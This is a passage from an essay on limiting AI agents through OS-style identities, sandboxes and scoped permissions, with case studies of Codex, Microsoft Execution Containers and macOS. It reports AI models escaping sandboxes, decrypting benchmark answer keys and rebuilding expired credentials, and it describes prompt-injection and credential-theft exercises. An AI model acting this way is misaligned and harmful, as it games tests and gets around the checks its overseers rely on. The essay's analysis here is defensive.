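Some of the harm an assistant can do is irreversible. Ana can change a leaked password, but she cannot recall a message once a stranger has received it. Li and colleagues found that agents lack transactions, the mechanism that lets a database cancel half-finished changes. Some agents can rewind the conversation and the code they have written, but they cannot take back messages that have already left the machine. If Ana could undo everything, she could let the assistant work freely and correct it afterwards.

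### Why the assistant needs its own name

These premises support limits on what the assistant may do, but they do not by themselves show that it needs a separate identity, because a system can restrict a program that runs under Ana's account, as Janus and the Mac sandbox did.

The reason to give an assistant its own identity is accountability. If the assistant acts as Ana, her mail service records its actions as hers, so she cannot tell from the record which of them deleted a message. The assistant's own log is a poor substitute because, as Li and colleagues found, the assistant writes it to files that its tools can change. A separate identity would also let Ana withdraw the assistant's access without changing her own password.

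Giving the assistant its own account does not solve everything. Anthropic observes that after an injected instruction has led an agent to steal data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An entry under the assistant's name would show that the assistant sent the invoices, but not that it did so because of instructions in a stranger's email. And if the assistant's account had full access to Ana's mail, it could do as much harm as before.

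Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should have its own principal identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. A blend makes sense because a shared assistant that uses its own access for whoever asks could become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Its requests should therefore identify both the assistant and the person it is working for. Multics identifiers, which were divided into compartments, could have held similar information.

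### Tidying an inbox

Suppose Ana gives her assistant full access to her mail and tells it to tidy her inbox. Three different causes could lead to harm.

The harm could come from injected text. A stranger's message tells the assistant to forward Ana's invoices to an outside address, and it does.

The assistant could also make an honest mistake. Ana gives it a vague instruction to "tidy" because she wants the newsletters out of the way. The assistant thinks she wants it to delete anything older than a year, and it permanently deletes the receipts she needs for her tax return.

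The assistant could also pursue an aim that Ana does not share, even without malice or consciousness. Developers train models by rewarding success at tasks, and a model can learn to pursue something that usually goes with success instead of what the user wanted. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. An assistant with a similar tendency might try to keep Ana's inbox empty for its own sake, and set up a rule that hides all her new mail.

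| Cause | Who chose the harmful action | What might make it less likely | A limit that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | The stranger | Training the model to resist injection | No sending to new addresses |
| Honest mistake | The assistant, guessing what Ana meant | Clearer instructions, or a question before deleting | No permanent deletion |
| An aim Ana does not share | The assistant, against what Ana meant | Better training of its goals | No changes to mail settings |

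In each case, the mail service receives a valid request from Ana's account and carries it out. The three limits in the last column work whatever led the assistant to make the request. If a stranger's message told it to delete her receipts, the limit on deletion would stop that too. Anthropic likewise points out that nobody can steal passwords and keys from a sandbox they never enter.

The cause does affect how strong the limit has to be. An assistant that has misunderstood Ana will probably stop or ask her what to do when the mail service blocks a deletion. An attacker will try another message. A model pursuing its own aim may look for another way to delete the receipts, such as moving them to the bin and then emptying it. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Better models might therefore reduce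 the risk of mistakes but need stronger boundaries.

Limits of this kind do not prevent an assistant from doing harm with the permissions it has. For example, an assistant allowed to archive messages could archive a letter from the tax office that the user needs to see.

### Four comparisons with older systems

Researchers and companies have compared agents to several parts of older systems, and the comparisons lead to different protections.

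The position paper treats the model as a hostile process. A kernel has to handle any system call safely, even from a program that an attacker wrote. Likewise, a reference monitor outside the model should check every action the model requests before it takes effect. The trusted computing base includes the monitor, the policy it enforces and the sandbox, but not the model.

To support the comparison, the researchers took eleven attacks on agents reported in 2024 and 2025 and identified which security principles each one violated. Most violated more than one.

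| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: private data must not reach people who should not have it | 11 | A message led Microsoft's Copilot to put private data into a link |
| Least privilege | 6 | Claude Code could run a network command without approval, and an attacker used it to leak secrets |
| Complete mediation | 3 | An encoded file slipped past the checks in DeepSeek's chatbot |
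| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | An outside document planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory |
| Allowing for human weaknesses | 2 | A web page talked an agent into running a harmful command, as a scam might do to a person |

The list shows that old principles describe new attacks well, but not how common each failure is. Ten of the eleven reports came from one researcher, J. Rehberger, whose blog is among the paper's listed affiliations, so the list partly reflects the kind of flaw he looks for. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, the paper counts the ChatGPT attack as a failure of least privilege in its discussion but not in its summary table.

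Comparing an agent to a process has an acknowledged weakness. Unlike most phone apps, an agent has no fixed purpose, so nobody can declare in advance what it needs. Writing a policy for every task is an unsolved problem.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, the software around it to the kernel, and the agent's tools to system calls. If a person falls for a phishing email and installs a malicious program, the operating system should still protect everyone else. Pirch and colleagues want the same protection when a stranger has manipulated the model.

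Researchers studied four open-source agents that work with their users' files, accounts and messages: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the material the model reads before it chooses an action. They also enforced limits on files at the same level of privilege as the code that handled incoming text. On Unix, this would be like letting a text editor decide which files it may open. NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox, had more operating-system protections than the others. The researchers concluded that well-known techniques could fix many of the flaws, though some features of agents are insecure by design.

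Ana's assistant works almost entirely on files it doesn't own, so an ordinary Unix account doesn't quite fit. The assistant would need an account that owns very little and has permission to use a small part of what Ana owns.

Li and colleagues instead compare the whole agent to an operating system and the model to its processor. Like an operating system, an agent starts processes, manages files, uses the network and keeps notes between sessions. The paper's title refers to ring 0, the most privileged ring, as in Multics.

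Researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for each in AI agents. Only 11 had a counterpart that worked essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits, and logs that a program cannot alter. The researchers then tested 25 of the 116 on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and as a result changed two verdicts and refined seven. Most of the other verdicts rest on their reading of documentation and design.

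The total of 65 somewhat overstates the danger, because the computer's operating system can supply some of what the agent lacks, such as a limit on memory. But Li and colleagues are right that a sandbox does not change how the agent inside it works. The agent still acts with the same authority on a stranger's email as on Ana's request.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommends treating AI models as insiders, meaning actors who already have legitimate access to an organisation's systems. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) explains that this is "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor can make mistakes or fall under somebody else's control. Companies already give their staff identities, limit their access, and log what they do. He wants the same for models, with controls outside the model, records it cannot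 tamper with, and a way for an authorised person to stop it mid-task. According to an essay by a consultant, *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November of that year that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

The comparison is easy for managers to understand, and it best explains why an agent needs a name. But the threat of losing their jobs or going to prison helps keep human insiders honest, and a company cannot count on either threat to deter a model. The comparison also only works for an organisation with people to read the logs, and Ana is unlikely to read hers unless something has already gone wrong.

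| The model is like | What takes the kernel's part | What Ana would gain |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile process | A monitor outside the model | A check on each action before it happens |
| An untrusted user | The software around the model | An account for the assistant that covers part of her mail |
| The processor of an operating system | The agent itself, which lacks most protections | A way to undo changes, and a log the agent cannot edit |
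| An insider | The organisation's own controls | A record of the assistant's actions, and a way to stop it |

All four put enforcement outside the model. A check on each action and a separate account would help Ana most because they can prevent harm, while a log can only help her find it.

### Whether a robust model would be enough

If training can reduce successful injections to one in a thousand, perhaps more training can make them too rare to worry about. Users could then skip the trouble of setting up a reference monitor.

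An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows a gap in this objection. A researcher on the company's internal attack team emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. It read like routine work, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee started Claude Code with the prompt. Anthropic ran it 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Claude's defences are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them would have stopped the theft.

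Resistance to injection also does little to prevent harm from other causes. A model that ignores every injected instruction can still misunderstand "tidy". The position paper adds that a model may behave differently when someone repeats or rewords the same request, so its judgement is a poor basis for a guarantee. Using another model as a guard reduces the risk but has the same weakness. In one mode of Claude Code, a model reviews the agent's actions but still lets through about 17% of those that go beyond what the user asked for.

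The objection is right that a monitor cannot replace a good model. A monitor enforces the policy it is given, and the researchers concede that nobody can yet verify that a policy matches what the user meant. Within the policy's limits, which are for cases where the model's judgement fails, only that judgement determines which of Ana's messages end up in the archive.

### Whether a capable model would defeat any boundary

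The opposite objection is that a capable enough model will break out of any boundary, so having one gives a false sense of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

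The position paper responds that those controls did not fully follow the established principles, so their failure does not show that containment is impossible. This is fair, but someone could say the same after any escape, so Ana cannot use it to judge how much to trust a given boundary.

Anthropic's experience with its own products is more informative. Widely used isolation tools, which other people had attacked and repaired for years, held up. The failures were in parts the company had built itself, including a filter on outgoing traffic that let files leave through an approved address. One company's account of its own products is limited evidence, and stronger models may find flaws in the older tools too. Still, the experience supports Anderson's requirement that the checking component be small enough to test completely, and it suggests first inspecting the routes by which data is allowed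 to leave.

Tightening rules outside the model also has more predictable effects than training the model. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission closes a route and opens no new ones. By contrast, Anthropic's constitution notes that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it behaves elsewhere.

Even if every boundary could fail, Ana would still be better off putting one around her assistant than giving it all her authority, because the model may fail to get past the boundary or may set off an alarm while trying. Since it might still escape, she also has reason to keep the most valuable things out of its reach altogether. If it never has her bank password, it cannot leak the password after escaping.

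### Whether limits obstruct the user

The objection that will probably matter most in practice is that the assistant belongs to Ana, and a limit can stop it from doing exactly what she wants. Sourcetree's developers made the same complaint about desktop sandboxes. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life. People also switch off protections that annoy them. One of the eleven attacks, on the code editor Cursor, worked only if the developer had turned off some or all of the confirmation prompts.

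A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts. Claude Code at first asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. When the company added a sandbox in which the agent could work largely without asking, prompts fell by 84%. The agent could have this freedom because mistakes inside the sandbox could do less damage.

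The trouble is also smaller if the limits focus on harm that Ana could not repair. *17,600 Actions*, a blog post by Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, recommends explicit authorisation for actions that destroy something or reach another system, and very little friction for routine, reversible ones. Ana's assistant could then archive and sort messages freely, but would need her agreement to send one to a new address or delete one permanently.

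A separate identity helps here too. If the mail service cannot distinguish the assistant from Ana, it cannot stop the assistant from deleting her letters without also stopping her. If the assistant has its own identity, the service can restrict it without reducing Ana's authority. She can still delete anything herself, and loses only some of the convenience of having the assistant do it.

Ana should also be able to relax a limit when she has a reason to. If she could do so just by telling the assistant, a stranger could do the same by sending it a message that imitates her. Her decision has to reach the system by a route the assistant cannot use. Windows tries to provide one by asking for administrator approval on a separate screen. This does not help when somebody has deceived the user, as in Anthropic's exercise. An employer can set some limits that staff cannot lift, but at home Ana makes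 the rules, so a fraudster can get past a limit by persuading her to lift it.

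## How operating systems and agent makers now confine agents

Coding agents are hard to confine because they have to work in their users' own folders with their users' tools. OpenAI's Codex is a well-documented example, especially on Windows, where OpenAI had to build much of the boundary itself.

Codex's model runs in the cloud, but the software around it, called the harness, runs on the user's computer and carries out the model's commands. By default, those commands would have all the user's authority. OpenAI engineer David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve almost every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. OpenAI had published its solution by June 2026, when InfoQ reported on it in *How OpenAI Built a Secure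 Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents*.

The aim was to enforce Codex's default rules, which let a command read files almost anywhere but write only in the workspace, the folder where the user started Codex. The rules also block internet access unless the user allows it, and they apply to every process the command starts.

### Three Windows mechanisms that did not fit

Suppose Ana uses Codex to improve her shop's website, which she keeps in a folder called `shop`. Wiesen's team considered three ways Windows could already confine the commands Codex runs.

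AppContainer, the sandbox for UWP apps, has a strong boundary enforced by the operating system, but it suits an app whose developer knows in advance what it will need to access. Codex may run Git, Python, a package installer or any other program the model chooses, so nobody could list everything it will need to access.

Windows Sandbox starts a temporary virtual machine with a clean copy of Windows and discards it afterwards. It can run almost any program, and its boundary is stronger still. But Ana wants Codex to change her real files with her installed tools, so she would have to set up those tools again in the sandbox and move files in and out. Home editions of Windows also lack the feature.

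Integrity levels looked more promising. OpenAI could have run commands at low integrity and marked `shop` as low too, and Windows would then have stopped the commands from writing to most other places. But the low label on `shop` would also have let any other low-integrity program on Ana's laptop, such as a browser component that an attacker had taken over, change her site.

### Two checks on every write

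The team built its own boundary from access-control lists and a special kind of token. Windows identifies each user, group and login session by a security identifier, or SID, and access-control lists consist of permissions for SIDs. A program can also create a SID that belongs to nobody and put it on those lists. Codex uses one called `sandbox-write`:

1. When Codex sets up the sandbox, it gives `sandbox-write` permission to change files in the workspace and in any other folders the user has named in Codex's settings.
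2. It explicitly refuses `sandbox-write` permission to change three folders inside the workspace, called `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.
3. Codex starts each command with a write-restricted token. Besides the usual identity, this token carries a second list of SIDs, which contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone.
4. When the command tries to change a file, Windows checks twice. The usual identity must have permission, and so must at least one SID on the second list.

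The table shows how this works in the first version of the sandbox, where commands ran under Ana's own account. In this example, the login session and the Everyone group have no permission to change the files.

| File the command tries to change | Ana has permission? | `sandbox-write` has permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page in `shop` | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| A file in `shop` that Ana may only read | No | Yes | Refused |
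| A script in `shop/.git` | Yes | No | Refused |
| One of Ana's letters | Yes | No | Refused |

Hardy's compiler failed because the system accepted a request if either of the compiler's two authorities covered it. With a write-restricted token, the system accepts a write only if both of the command's authorities cover it, so the command cannot overwrite Ana's letters using her authority alone.

Wiesen doesn't explain why the three folders are refused, but it is probably because their contents affect what happens later. Git keeps a project's history in `.git`, along with scripts that it runs automatically. A command that could write there might plant a script, which would run with Ana's full authority the next time she used Git herself. The rule also protects the versions of the site she has already saved in Git. The command can still ruin the current pages, because it has to be able to change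 them.

### Why blocking the network required separate accounts

The team wanted the first version to work without administrator approval, which ruled out Windows Firewall. Codex instead changed the settings that commands inherited, so that programs would send their web traffic to an address where nothing was listening and would find dummy versions of the remote-login program SSH before the real one. This kept many ordinary tools off the network. But a malicious program could ignore the settings and connect directly, as could a harmless program with its own networking code.

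Wiesen considered this too weak and decided to ask for administrator approval after all. Even then, no firewall rule could pick out only the commands that Codex had started:

| What the rule could match | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| The `sandbox-write` SID | The firewall cannot match a SID that is only on a token's second list |
| The Codex program | The rule would miss programs that Codex starts, such as Git and Python |
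| The Python program | The rule would also block Python when Ana runs it herself |
| Ana's account | The rule would block everything she does |
| A port or address | The rule would block a type of traffic, whichever process sent it |

The firewall can match a user account, so the commands needed separate accounts. With the administrator's approval, Codex now creates two, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the first. Commands still have a write-restricted token, but the token is now usually for one of these accounts instead of Ana's.

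Using separate accounts required further work. Windows does not normally let one user read another's personal folders, so setup has to give the new accounts permission to read Ana's. This can take a long time, so Codex does it in the background. Codex also has to keep the accounts' passwords, which it encrypts and stores where the accounts cannot read them. Finally, the harness runs as Ana, and Windows would not let it reliably start a restricted process under another account. It therefore starts a small helper program under the sandbox account. The helper restricts its own token and runs the command.

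Android had already used this approach on phones, giving each app its own user ID. OpenAI created the accounts for the firewall, but they also help with accountability because Windows can distinguish Ana's processes from the commands Codex runs for her.

The boundary prevents damage much better than it keeps secrets. The accounts can read most of what Ana can read, so her letters stay private only while the commands are offline. If she lets a command use the internet after the agent has read a stranger's instructions, the command could send her letters out. The harness still runs as Ana, so it is part of the trusted computing base, along with the setup program and the helper. Wiesen's account is good evidence of why the sandbox was designed this way, but not of how well it resists an attacker, because he reports no attempts to break the finished version.

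### Codex on macOS and Linux

Codex could use a simpler design on the Mac because macOS can restrict a process and all its descendants without giving them a new account. Codex writes a rules file and starts the command under Seatbelt, the sandbox that Apple introduced in 2007. To change the limits, Codex can generate different rules, whereas on Windows it may have to alter the permissions on many files. The drawback is that Codex starts Seatbelt with a macOS command that Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described as badly under-documented.

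Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* found in November 2025 that Codex combined two kernel features on Linux. Landlock restricted which files a command could reach, and seccomp blocked the system calls it would need to use the network. Wiesen also mentions bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with its own view of the file system, containing only what the caller puts there. All three mechanisms limit what a command can do without giving it a separate account or identity.

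### Microsoft Execution Containers

Few agent makers had the resources to repeat OpenAI's work on Windows. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2 June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), open-source software that developers can build into their agents. Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October.

In the simplest case, an agent uses it like this:

1. The model writes a command, and the agent's harness passes it to MXC with a policy. The policy might let the command read the user's programming tools, change one folder, connect to one server and run for 30 seconds.
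2. MXC translates the policy into whatever the computer's operating system offers. In the preview it used a Windows process container by default, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.
3. The operating system runs the command within those limits and refuses anything else.
4. The harness receives the output, or an error if the command failed.

The harness can supply a new policy for each command, so it does not need to predict everything the agent will do. That removes part of Wiesen's objection to AppContainer. The preview also included functions that listed the folders containing the user's tools and temporary files, so developers did not have to find them by hand. But someone still has to decide what each command should be allowed to do.

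Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a web site. The agent needs to change the site's files and run the tools that build and test them. It may also need to read the live server's configuration, but should not change it. An unconfined agent might edit the configuration because that was the quickest way to finish. If the developer sets a boundary, Windows refuses the edit, whatever the reason for it. The example covers only unwanted changes. Server configurations often contain passwords, so a careful developer would also limit where the agent could send what it read.

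The announcement states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", and that the policy therefore stays outside the control of whatever is in the container. How much protection this gives depends on what the developer puts inside. MXC can contain a single command, a plug-in, the harness or the whole agent. If only the commands are inside, the harness chooses their policy while also handling text from strangers. An injected instruction could not make a command break out of its container, but it might cause a badly designed harness to start the next command with a looser policy. Putting the whole agent inside, under a policy set by the user or an administrator, prevents this.

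According to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), an agent that reaches a limit can explain why it cannot finish, look for a safe alternative, or, where the system supports it, request permission from the user or an administrator. These options help a well-behaved agent, but they also give a manipulated agent another chance to ask for permission.

### Separate sessions and separate names

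Process isolation, the arrangement described above, keeps commands quick because they run within the user's own environment. With session isolation, Windows separates the agent further by giving it a different user account and its own login session, with a separate desktop, clipboard and input devices. The agent cannot read what Ana copies, draw a false window on her screen or send clicks to her other programs. Like Ben, who shared a machine with Ana but had his own account, it needs permission to use her files.

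A separate account also gives the agent its own identity. According to Microsoft's June post, Windows assigns the session either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts, and attributes everything that happens in the container to that identity. The first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, which suits long-running background work but not an agent that has to click through a program's windows.

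The arrangement for coding agents is weaker. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes running such an agent in the user's own session, where Windows can tag its processes as started by an agent. It says that Entra "will help" distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which the October announcement also described as coming soon. Until then, when Ana's coding agent contacts a service with her login, its requests still appear to come from Ana.

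Companies can also set the policy themselves instead of leaving it to the agent's developer. Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's computers, is meant to let administrators require MXC and set rules for files. Microsoft described this in June, but Millward reported in October that it was not yet available. By 20 November, Nair (2026) was explaining the new policies to administrators in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*. Ana has no administrator at home, so she depends on the limits her agent's developer chose.

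### How strong the containers are

In June, Microsoft warned in notes published with the code that some of the policies the code generated were too permissive, and that nobody should yet treat them as security boundaries. On Windows, the preview could not block individual folders within an allowed area or filter network connections by destination. The company Origin studied the code at that stage and described how the isolation worked, but did not determine whether it would hold.

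Version 1.0 followed in October. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, cautions that general availability is not a security certification and that the available controls differ between systems. It advises developers not to run a command if the isolation they need is missing.

A process container shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let a command escape. Microsoft acknowledges that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and its alternative is to run each risky task in a very small virtual machine. The processor's virtualisation features would separate the agent's kernel from Ana's. This option was still experimental in October.

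Agent makers have adopted MXC quickly. Millward lists Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and Replit among the agents that support it, and expects Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity to follow. But an agent maker can leave MXC out, and Windows will then run the agent with its user's authority, like any other program. App developers avoided UWP in the same way. Agent makers have a stronger reason to accept the limits than app developers did, because a contained agent can work longer without asking its user for approval.

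### Full Disk Access on the Mac

On the Mac, Apple limits agents mainly by requiring apps to get the user's consent before reading certain private data. The Full Disk Access permission removes most of these limits at once, so an app that has it can read the user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple created it for programs such as backup tools, which have to copy everything.

Other programs came to depend on it. Heer (2026) writes in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that he has given it to disk utilities, the drawing program Sketch and Terminal so that they don't interrupt him with requests. Granting it to Terminal matters particularly for agents because macOS generally treats a command as part of the app that started it. So if Terminal can read Ana's messages, a coding agent she starts from Terminal can too.

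In autumn 2026 the journalist Jason Aten wrote in *Inc.* that Muse, an AI agent from Meta, had read and uploaded his Messages database without permission. According to Heer's summary, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that this required Full Disk Access and a connector for Messages inside Muse. Aten said he had declined the connector but later found it switched on. His second article implied that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read the data.

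Heer found the sequence of events confusing, and so did Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer who tried to reproduce it. Johnson concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. That is the most likely explanation, because macOS otherwise protects the database. It is still unclear whether Muse turned on a connector that Aten had refused, which would be Meta's fault. If Muse could still open the database after Aten withdrew the permission, macOS may have a flaw. A simpler possibility is that Muse copied the messages before Aten withdrew the permission.

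Apple responded to the wider problem on 2 October, without naming any company. It said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose everything on a system without the user fully understanding this. Apple said the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable, so it would add controls to let people grant the permission "only with very explicit user action". It did not describe these controls or give a date for them.

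Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, explains why asking users for permission may not be enough. An iPhone app cannot read a person's email or encrypted messages, even if they agree to everything it asks for. Many people expect the same of a Mac, so they agree to every request and assume that Apple would not let them do anything really dangerous. But on a Mac, agreeing to every request gives an app access to nearly everything on the startup drive. Gruber offers no measurements, but the argument fits Felt and colleagues' finding that few Android users understood permissions.

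Gruber is also concerned for experienced users. Several of his own programs need Full Disk Access, and he would find them much less useful if he had to approve each use. He hopes Apple will still let such users read a frightening warning, accept it and carry on as before.

Developers have two further objections, and both are sound. First, Apple offers no narrower permission, so an agent that needs one mailbox must ask for the same access as a program that copies the whole disk. A sterner warning doesn't reduce that access. An operating system can instead share only what the user selects, as Android's new contact picker does. Second, the Mac keeps no record that would show people how an app has used the permission. Such a record might have settled the dispute over Muse, in which outsiders had to rely on Aten's recollections, Meta's explanation and Johnson's experiments.

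Stricter controls would also put outside agents at a greater competitive disadvantage to Siri, Apple's own assistant, which has been able to read and send messages since Apple built it into the iPhone in 2011. Heer notes that in macOS Golden Gate, Siri and Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can use an app's data unless the user excludes that app. Outside agents have to ask for access. Heer doubts that Apple's motive is to protect Siri, and the risk from outside agents is real whatever the motive. But Apple is exempting its own assistant from the rules it writes, although Siri also reads text from strangers. The European Union wants to require Apple to open some of this access on the iPhone under its Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms.

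### Assistants that act inside other phone apps

On phones, an assistant cannot access another app's files, so it has to request actions from the app. Apple's App Intents framework lets developers describe actions their apps can perform, such as sending a message or finding a photo, so that Siri can call them. Android has a similar feature called AppFunctions, and an app needs a special permission to call another app's functions.

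Suppose Ana tells her assistant to send Ben a photo:

1. The assistant finds that her chat app offers an action for sending pictures.
2. It calls the action with Ben's name and the photo.
3. The chat app sends the message, using its own files and Ana's account.
4. The assistant learns whether the action succeeded, and whatever else the chat app's developer has chosen to return.

The assistant never accesses the chat app's database, and it can take only the actions the app's developer has offered. This preserves Android's rule that the user, the developers and the platform must all agree to an action. It also lets an assistant without a fixed purpose work, because each app declares its own actions and nobody has to predict every task a user might request.

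When the chat app acts on a request, it can detect that the request came through the assistant, but not whether Ana or a stranger's text prompted it. This weakness could make the chat app a confused deputy, as the Android Settings app was when it switched Wi-Fi on and off for any app that requested it. Developers can require confirmation for a sensitive action, which is sensible before sending a message to somebody new.

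Many apps offer no such actions. On Android, an assistant can still operate these apps if the user enables it as an accessibility service. Such services, which are meant to help disabled people, can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. An assistant with this access can read whatever the apps display, including a bank balance, so it has far more authority than most tasks require.

### The systems compared

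| System | Whose identity the agent has | Files | Network | Who sets the policy | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on Windows | An account that Codex creates | Reads almost everything, writes in the workspace | Blocked unless the user allows it | OpenAI, and the user through settings | Yes, after setup |
| Codex on macOS and Linux | The user's | Reads almost everything, writes in the workspace | Blocked unless the user allows it | OpenAI, and the user through settings | Yes |
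| MXC process isolation | The user's, with a tag where Windows supports it | Those the policy lists | Those the policy allows | The agent's developer, or an administrator | Only in agents that adopt it |
| MXC session isolation | A separate local or Entra account | Those the account and policy allow | Those the policy allows | The agent's developer, or an administrator | Only in agents that adopt it |
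| Mac app with Full Disk Access | The user's | Nearly everything on the startup drive | The permission sets no limit | The user, within Apple's rules | No, the user has to grant it |
| Assistant app on a phone | The app's own | Its own, and what the user shares | Usually open | The platform, the developers and the user | Yes, for every app |

Codex and MXC control the network most tightly, so they are better suited to stopping leaks. A phone protects other apps' data well, but once Ana has shared something with an assistant, the phone's sandbox does not stop the assistant from sending it elsewhere.

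The table covers only what an agent can do on the device. Limits on Ana's laptop do not restrict what her agent does in the services it logs in to, such as her mail account. CodeReport Global gives the example of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. If Ana's policy allows GitHub and her agent has her login, the agent can delete a project there from inside a perfectly secure container, unless GitHub gives the agent less authority than Ana has.

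## Giving an agent authority for one task

Suppose Ana's assistant runs in a flawless sandbox. It can connect only to her mail service, where she lets it read and send messages, and it cannot open her other files. A stranger sends Ana an email instructing the assistant to forward her invoices to an outside address. The stranger gets the invoices without the assistant breaking any rule, because it is allowed to read them and to send messages.

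Taking away the assistant's permission to send would prevent this, but Ana sometimes needs it to send things. On Monday she asks for a summary of her newsletters, which doesn't require sending anything. On Tuesday she asks the assistant to send the invoices to her accountant, which takes the same two steps as the theft and differs only in the recipient. An assistant's purpose changes with each request, unlike a phone app's, so a list of permissions that covers everything Ana might ask for allows more than any single task needs.

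### Permissions that fit the task

Many services offer an agent only full access or none. To let her assistant add one event to her calendar, Ana may also have to let it read and delete everything there. Sharma and Grossman (2026) designed *AC4A*, an access-control system for agents, to divide such access into smaller permissions.

A permission in AC4A consists of some resources and an action. Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, much as Unix arranges files in directories. A calendar might use years, months and days, so that `Year(2026)::Month(December)::Day(14)` with the action `read` covers one day's events. Suppose Ana asks whether she is free from 14 to 16 December:

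1. The assistant calls the calendar, and AC4A intercepts the call.
2. The calendar application works out that the call needs to read three days.
3. AC4A subtracts the days that the assistant's permissions cover. If it has permissions for 14 and 15 December, one day remains.
4. If another permission covers 16 December, nothing remains and the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it.

AC4A repeats this check for each action, so permission to read never counts as permission to write. Sharma and Grossman illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical agent that is asked to find room in a calendar for a meeting and deletes an event to make room. The same scheme works for agents that use web pages, if the site's developer states which part of a page shows which resource.

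AC4A checks whether a permission covers an action, not whether the action is the right one. It also relies on each application to describe its own calls correctly. A permission can reveal more than it covers, since an agent with access to one week can learn something about the next from an event marked "weekly". Ana still has to choose the permissions and remove them afterwards.

Some systems grant permissions that expire automatically. In an early test of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for finding and fixing faults in systems on its Azure cloud, the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use. Microsoft described this and three other incidents in August 2026, none of which involved an attacker.

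Microsoft now lets an agent use credentials without holding them. The code the model writes runs in a small virtual machine. When a tool there needs to log in to a service, it receives a placeholder that is useless on its own. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with a real credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a placeholder for adding code to one GitHub project does not work on another.

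Some of the agent's authority lasts longer. According to Microsoft's *Security overview*, the tokens for the agent's own identity last about an hour. When the agent lacks a permission, it can ask to borrow a user's. In a long investigation, Microsoft lets the agent reuse the borrowed token for every operation in that task, but not in other tasks. A task can include one request or dozens, and a misled agent can do more harm in a longer one.

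A short-lived credential also doesn't prevent a wrong decision. In another of the incidents, Microsoft's agent was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case where shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with authority that was valid throughout.

### Turning a sentence into a policy

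Someone has to work out which permissions a request needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a programmer tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to GitLab or the programmer's browser session.

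If the programmer then asks for a summary of issue 745, the policy has to change. The system could clear the agent's memory, which is safe but discards useful work. If it keeps the memory, it has to choose new permissions while the agent holds text that a stranger may have written. The agent might find that issue 745 depends on another issue and try to read that too. A helpful assistant would do so, but an attacker could plant the reference to the other issue.

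"Tidy my inbox" is harder, because the words don't say what should happen to any message. The request also looks different at each level where a system could check it:

| Level | What a check at this level would see |
|---|---|
| Ana's words | "Tidy my inbox" |
| The assistant's plan | Archive newsletters, delete expired offers |
| The mail service | Move one message to the archive |
| The web request | A message to a particular address at the mail service |
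| The system call | A program sending encrypted data to the mail server |

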